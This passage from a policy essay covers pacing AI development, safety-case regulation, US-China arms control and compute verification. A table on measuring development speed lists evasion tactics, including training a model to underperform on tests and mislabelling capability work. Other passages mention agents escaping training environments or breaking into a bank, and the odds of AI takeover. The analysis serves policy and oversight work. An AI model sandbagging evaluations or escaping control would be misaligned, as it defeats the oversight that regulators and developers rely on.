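A government could also limit risk instead of speed. In a regime sketched by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Gan's scenario, each company has to make a safety case. Third-party assessors estimate how much risk the company is running, and the government caps it. A company over the cap has to add safeguards or wait. A company that finds an easier way to be safe can go faster, so the regime rewards safety research, which a fixed waiting period doesn't.

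Gan reports that the group thinks this regime would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Both figures are judgments. To fit the lower estimate into the model, Gan treats the regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, during which safety research continues. If the starting risk were 25%, the same proportional cut in the hazard would lower it to 10%. None of this shows how long assessors would delay a real company, or whether they would know when to let it proceed.

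OpenAI has published its idea of a safety case that a developer would make before training a model, and is trying to put it into practice. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, isn't sure this would be enough but thinks full implementation would be a huge improvement.

The hard part is estimating the risk. Paul Christiano was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026 and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at about even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticizes precise numbers of this kind. Its two writers say they have no special knowledge of AI, but they have spent years studying predictions of environmental catastrophe, and they want to see specifically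 how each predicted disaster would happen.

A cap of 1% would stop every frontier developer if the assessors agreed with Christiano, but might stop none if they agreed with his critics. A company that could choose its assessor would pick the more relaxed one, so the government could require two assessments and use the higher estimate. It could also ask narrower questions that can be answered more reliably, such as whether a team of skilled attackers can steal the model, or whether agents can escape from their training environment. Those questions would catch the failures of 2026, but perhaps not a failure that nobody has thought of.

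### Measuring speed, and cheating

A speed limit needs something to measure, and a developer could get around each of the obvious candidates.

| Measure | How a regulator would check it | How a developer could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train a model | Count the chips and the hours | Find more efficient methods, or add abilities after the main training |
| Share of computing power spent on capability research | Inspect records of what each job was for | Label capability work as safety or customer work |
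| Days before a new model does research | Inspect records of which model ran each job | Use a smaller model trained on the new one's outputs |
| Scores on a set of tests | Run the tests | Train the model to do worse on them |
| How much AI speeds up research | Compare similar projects with and without AI help | Offer the evaluators projects in which AI helped little |

A limit on the share of computing power used for research also loosens as a developer's total grows, even if everyone is honest. In Gan's scenario, that total doubles every six months. A company with 100 units and a 10% limit could use 10 for research at first. Eighteen months later, it would have 800 units and could use 80 for research without breaking the rule. A regulator would have to tighten the limit every few months or set it as an absolute amount.

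It would be safer to use several measures together. A developer that trained its model to fail tests would still have to explain why customers found it so capable, and one that mislabelled its research would have a successor ready suspiciously early. Unlike a pledge among developers, the law can also make false reporting a crime, compel engineers to testify and protect whistleblowers. Embedded evaluators would see records as the work happened, so a company couldn't alter them before an inspection.

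### Objections to a stronger regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, the start-up founder who accused the leading developers of shutting out new competitors, also complains that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI and not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. *Policy on the AI Exponential* does call for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", but only in a clause. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that the worry is justified, since the government's threat would have been much stronger if it could also have blocked the next Claude. A law could reduce this danger by applying one published test to every developer, setting a deadline for decisions and letting companies appeal quickly to a court.

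Large companies could also capture the regulator. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. A government short of experts might well adopt its standards as law, and three competitors would then have written the rules for everyone else. The government could reasonably use the new body's technical work but let people who don't profit from the risk decide how much of it is acceptable.

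Slowing AI progress also delays its benefits. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, mention new cures and abundant robotic labour among the possible benefits, and if a cure arrives a year later, some people will die who would otherwise have lived. A catastrophe would destroy the same benefits for good, so whether a year's delay is worthwhile depends on how much danger it removes. The rules can limit the loss. A waiting period on research leaves existing models on sale and may free computing power to run them for more customers.

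Many governments also know too little to regulate well. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suggests that China may be stealing model weights from American companies, and so may have fuller access to frontier models than the US government does. This lack of knowledge is a reason for governments to start by getting access to models and hiring staff. An agency that had spent a year reading evaluators' reports would be much better able to limit the pace of capability progress than one created during a crisis. The agency would have to start work before anyone is certain it is needed, so the government would be spending money on a danger that may turn out to be small.

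The hardest objection to answer by national law alone is that foreign rivals would overtake a country that slowed down. Amodei replies that American developers are far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that the United States can slow China by other means, such as controls on chip exports.

### What could pass

American voters would probably accept stricter rules. Wiblin cites polls in which four in five people want AI safety rules even if they slow development, and 67% think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2% think it is advancing too slowly. In the November elections Democrats won 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join them, and several Republican senators already want to act.

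But Trump opposes both pacing and binding regulation, and he can veto a bill. Overriding a veto would take the votes of about 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects that to be very difficult at the present level of concern, unless the sponsors weaken the rules so much that the rules achieve little.

Congress could also make things worse by passing a weak federal law that bars states from making their own, which is known as preemption. Amodei opposed a 2025 attempt to block state AI laws without replacing them. He wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. He would let federal law override state law on subjects such as deepfakes and content labels, but not on frontier models.

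Wiblin thinks some narrower measures could win large majorities in both parties, above all a requirement that companies secure their model weights before training more powerful models. This would tie progress to a safeguard, and it appeals to people who care mainly about China. He also sees some support for mandatory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. Whistleblower protection would make a later limit on the pace of AI development much easier to enforce, because an engineer is more likely than an inspector to know that a job labelled "safety research" was really training the next model.

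## How can rival states restrain the race together?

A country that slows its own developers gives up less if its rivals slow down too. But no court or regulator could force the United States and China to keep an agreement to slow down, so each would keep it only while it preferred the agreement to a race. That preference depends largely on what each government thinks it would gain by winning.

### Why winning could be worse than holding back

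In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) borrow two assumptions from people who want the United States to race to superintelligence. One is that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The other is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but they argue that anyone who holds both should want to avoid the race, because such a large advantage brings three dangers.

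The most immediate danger of a race is war. If superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a strong reason to stop an American project before it succeeded, perhaps by cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres. The United States could avoid this only if China didn't understand the stakes, didn't know how far the project had got, or expected to win. If China didn't understand the stakes, there would be no race. The project would be very hard to hide because it would need such large data centres. And if China expected to win, the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Chinese theft of the research would erase the American lead, but preventing it would give China more reason to attack.

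Seeking a decisive advantage also makes loss of control more likely. Slow progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very fast jump in capability. That jump would leave engineers little time to check that their methods of control still worked, and a system able to defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's.

Even a system that obeyed orders would give a few people enormous power at home. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman think a race run quickly and in secret could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

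Rendall and colleagues point out that a race could cause a war even if nobody built superintelligence. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two rivals could both expect to win. But they see reasons to doubt that either would attack. Many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over research that looks harmless. The same disbelief would make those policymakers less interested in an agreement.

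Katzke and Futerman's argument applies only to people who believe in the decisive advantage. Someone who wants America to keep a general lead in technology can accept all of it, and Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that seeking such a lead doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

### A dilemma of trust

If victory is this dangerous, the race is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma and illustrate it with these payoffs:

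| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A state still does better to race if its rival races. But if its rival holds back, the state gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. By the same calculation as for two companies, restraint is better for state A when 10p > 2p + 1(1 − p), where p is the chance that state B holds back. A needs to be only about 11% confident that B will hold back, and even very imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence.

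The result depends heavily on valuing racing alone at 2. If it were worth 9, A would need to be 50% confident, and if it were worth more than 10, the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. The two sides of the debate therefore disagree mostly about how bad winning the race would be.

Katzke and Futerman also show how a frightened state could still race. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20% risk of China building it. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build. An agreement that reduced the second risk below 10% would reverse the decision, without requiring either government to put humanity ahead of its own country.

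### The case for keeping a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that with a healthy lead, the United States could "cash in" part of it for extra safety work and negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, calls an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

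Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence, then either accept American rules or lose a war that did tolerable damage. The plan also assumes that Washington would use its lead to work on safety, but they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety.

The lead may also be too short. Amodei estimates it at six to twelve months, but he hopes for an extra year or two. Even if the United States used its whole lead for safety, it would gain at most one year. The rest would have to come from a wider lead or from China's agreement.

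The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022 to widen its lead, and there is good evidence that this hurts Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on chips, not a lack of money. But Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tried to stop this with a new rule. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

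The controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. Bessent says China has ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy under licence because it is building its own supply, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. President Trump made the same point the day after meeting Xi Jinping: "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves" (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Chinese production could make a later agreement harder to verify, since foreign governments would know less about how many chips China had. But with fewer chips, China would have less spare capacity for a secret project.

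People who want America to keep its lead generally assume that China would cheat on an agreement, and that America will have time to slow down once it is far enough ahead. People who want an agreement assume that China fears the race too, and that inspectors will have time to notice a breach. Very sudden progress in AI would undermine both plans. A six-month lead would do little for safety if the dangerous part of the race lasted three weeks, and a country could succeed in cheating on a treaty before the next inspection.

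### Four ways to hold each other back

Rival states can restrain themselves without a treaty by taking **reciprocal steps**. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet cuts. The United States could likewise make its developers wait 60 days before using a new model for research, and keep the rule only if China did the same. Each step has to be small enough that a government could tolerate the other side cheating, which limits how much restraint this method can achieve. The 1991 promises also didn't provide for inspections, and the United States has since accused Russia of not fully keeping them.

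Sharing safety research is an easier step because it doesn't depend on trust. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state gains when a rival loses control of its weapons or its AI. Choosing what to share is difficult, since some methods that make a model obedient also make it more useful.

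**A treaty** could cap the computing power used to train a model or the amount of AI research that AI systems do themselves. Each side would comply because it preferred the treaty to a race and had enough evidence to believe that the other was complying. A fixed cap on computing power would become weaker as algorithms improved. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that needs 80,000 chips today would need 10,000 in two years. The treaty would have to lower its cap regularly, but Rendall and colleagues expect that developers could eventually build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A treaty might therefore provide safety for years, but probably not permanently.

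**A joint project** would put the most advanced research in one international organisation. States would stay in it because their own scientists would work there and could see what the others knew. The idea goes back to the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international ownership of dangerous atomic activities. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. A joint AI project would face the same quarrel over who gives up an advantage first. It would also create the concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman fear, though the few people in control would come from several countries.

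**Deterrence by sabotage** needs no agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any rival that comes close to dominance through AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might start by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, attack a data centre's power supply and finally bomb the data centre. If every government expects this, none has much reason to start a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that states make their threats clear and build data centres far from cities.

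The threat of sabotage may discourage states from openly racing to superintelligence, but it is a poor basis for a lasting peace because both sides would live with constant attacks that they could mistake for the start of a war. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a bid for AI dominance may look like an ordinary training run, so a government that acts early may attack a harmless project, and one that waits for proof may be too late. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that cyberattacks alone would work. A state that expects sabotage has good reason to hide its data centres or put them underground, which would make a treaty harder to verify.

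### What inspectors could see

Verification is easiest for things that are large, rare and expensive.

| Evidence | What it can show | How a state could hide a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and production | How much computing power a country could have | Smuggle chips or make them secretly |
| Construction and power use | Where large data centres are | Spread the work over many small sites |
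| Staff | Whether top researchers have moved to a secret project | Have them keep up their public work |
| Records from inside a data centre | What the chips are computing | Use a site that inspectors don't know about |
| Algorithms | Very little from outside | Keep them in an ordinary computer file |

The kind of chip developers used in 2024 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A cluster of 80,000 would use about 112 megawatts, as much as 90,000 American homes, and satellites could spot its buildings and power lines. A cluster of 10,000 would use 14 megawatts and could pass for a commercial data centre. Better algorithms let a cheater use fewer chips, which makes the project both cheaper and harder to find.

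Rival states can also spot a secret project when its researchers drop out of public view. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to warn Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Inspectors could interview researchers and protect those who report a breach.

Inspectors who find a data centre still need to learn what it is being used for. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, ask the developer for its training records and repeat small parts of the training to see whether the results matched. A developer couldn't easily invent records for a different model. But inspectors would need to know where nearly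 all the advanced chips are.

Inspections can also reveal too much. A state that shows enough to prove its compliance may show an enemy where it is weak. Katzke and Futerman draw on *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), in which Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman blame this problem for most failures to reach arms control agreements. The problem is worst for technologies that are found throughout the economy and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Katzke and Futerman concede that this describes AI in general, but they think a superintelligence project would be different because it would need unusually large data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product.

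That distinction looks weaker after 2026. The companies closest to automating AI research also serve millions of customers, and Anthropic's model writes most of the company's code. Superintelligence might come from many small improvements at an ordinary business rather than from a separate project. A treaty could require developers to separate research clusters from those that serve customers or the armed forces. Inspectors could then examine the research clusters closely without seeing the rest.

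### How soon must a breach come to light?

Suppose the United States and China are level and both agree to stop using AI to automate AI research. One of them secretly starts again. Its rival needs D months to discover the breach and another R months to restart its own research. If the secret project makes s months of ordinary progress each month, the cheater's lead will be

s × (D + R).

Say that a lead worth 12 months of ordinary progress would make cheating worthwhile. That is almost twice the present gap between American and Chinese models, which hasn't allowed the United States to dominate anyone. If the rival needs two months to restart, it has to discover the breach within these times:

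| Speed of the secret research | Latest useful discovery |
|---|---|
| Ordinary speed | 10 months |
| Twice as fast | 4 months |
| Three times as fast | 2 months |
| Five times as fast | 12 days |
| Six times as fast or more | No discovery is soon enough |

METR estimated in November that AI had roughly doubled the speed of research at Anthropic, so inspectors today would have about four months. That is enough time for satellite images, interviews and routine visits. If research ran at five times the ordinary speed, inspectors would need to monitor the chips almost continuously. An agreement is therefore much easier to verify before AI research accelerates. The rival could also shorten its restart time by keeping staff and chips ready, though that might look like preparation for cheating.

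Inspectors may also miss things. If research runs at three times the ordinary speed and they check once a month with a 50% chance of finding the breach, they get two chances, and the cheater escapes both a quarter of the time. Whether it would take that gamble depends on how much it fears a renewed race. Let W be the value of winning. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs of 10 for joint restraint and 1 for a race, cheating pays only if

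0.25W + 0.75 × 1 > 10, or W > 37.

With the milder payoffs of the original prisoner's dilemma, 3 for joint care and 2 for a race, a state gains by cheating if W, the value of victory, is more than 6. A state that merely dislikes the race would therefore cheat if it valued victory more than twice as much as lasting restraint, while a state that dreads the race would have to value victory almost four times as much. Governments that share a strong fear of the race can therefore rely on weaker inspections.

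### A treaty that worked and one that didn't

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles in under four years. Each let the other's inspectors visit its bases and watch the gates of a missile factory. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

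The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Some of the programme's scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too, so the lack of inspections may have encouraged the programme as well as hiding it.

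Computing power shares some of the features that made the missile treaty work. Advanced chips come from very few factories, and large clusters are hard to hide. But missiles, unlike chips, have no civilian use, so nobody lost business when the two countries destroyed theirs. Deleting a model is also less final than destroying a missile, because copies may survive.

AI research is more like biology, where a small team can make an important discovery and the same work may lead to a medicine or a weapon. A treaty that limited only algorithms would probably fail, as the Biological Weapons Convention did. A limit on large computing clusters has a better chance, as long as dangerous research still needs them.

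### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither had accepted a limit on its AI development. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements in which they announced both measures after Xi's visit to Washington in September. The White House announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council used nearly the same sentence but wrote "AI".

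The incident channel could be useful even without an agreement on limits. If AI agents escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese bank, the US government could say at once that the break-in was an accident and help to stop them. China would have little reason to believe this without evidence, so the two governments would need to decide beforehand which records to share.

According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng lead the US-China AI dialogue as part of their trade talks. They had held one session by late September and planned another before the end of November. Bessent suggested discussing uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China's foreign ministry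 also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI.

Trump seemed to want very little from the talks. Before the September summit, he wrote about AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. Xi said at the White House that AI should always stay under human control (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)).

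The plans became somewhat more specific in November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule. On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but WGCU notes that he gave no details or date. It is unclear whether the separate session due in November took place.

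Bessent also said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI. The agreement goes further than the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. The lack of a written text matters because the two governments describe even small things differently. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the name "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*).

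This promise would be very hard to verify even with an agreed text. An army could switch a weapon to autonomous control by changing its software, and a human who approves every suggestion in two seconds exercises little judgment. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless the two sides define which decisions must stay with humans.

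Having trade officials lead the dialogue gives it regular meetings and attention from both presidents, but also exposes it to trade disputes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the current trade truce ends on 10 January 2027 and that Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The incident channel would be safer with permanent staff who kept answering it during a tariff dispute. In September the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)), and the channel might be better placed there.

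### Shared values or shared fears?

Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire four years before he signed the missile treaty with it. Neither government had to approve of the other's political system, because the treaty specified only which missiles to destroy. A limit on computing power would require equally little agreement about how people should live.

But the two governments do need to fear the same thing. Each has a reason to race if it mainly fears the other, and a reason to hold back only if it also fears losing control of AI or a war that the race might start. Xi speaks of keeping AI under human control and Bessent of keeping human judgment "firmly in command", which sounds like a shared fear, but Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the technology was "almost completely good". Joint tests of dangerous models might do more than further declarations to create a shared fear,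 because each government would see the evidence for itself.

"Human control" also doesn't specify which humans. For the Chinese Communist Party, it may well include the party's control over what people read and say. A treaty that kept AI under human control in this sense could prevent a catastrophe and still let a government use AI against its own citizens. It might even have to promise the party that no foreign power would use AI to overthrow it, the kind of guarantee that Gruetzemacher and colleagues found rivals needed in their role-playing games. Someone who believes in universal human rights could reasonably sign such a treaty, because a war or a loss of control over AI would harm those citizens too, but should admit that the treaty does nothing to free them.

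Shared values matter much more for a joint project than for an agreement on limits. The partners in a joint project would have to decide what their AI should refuse to do, who could give it orders and whether it should answer a Chinese dissident's questions. The United States and China are far from agreeing on these questions, but they could still agree on how many chips a data centre may use.
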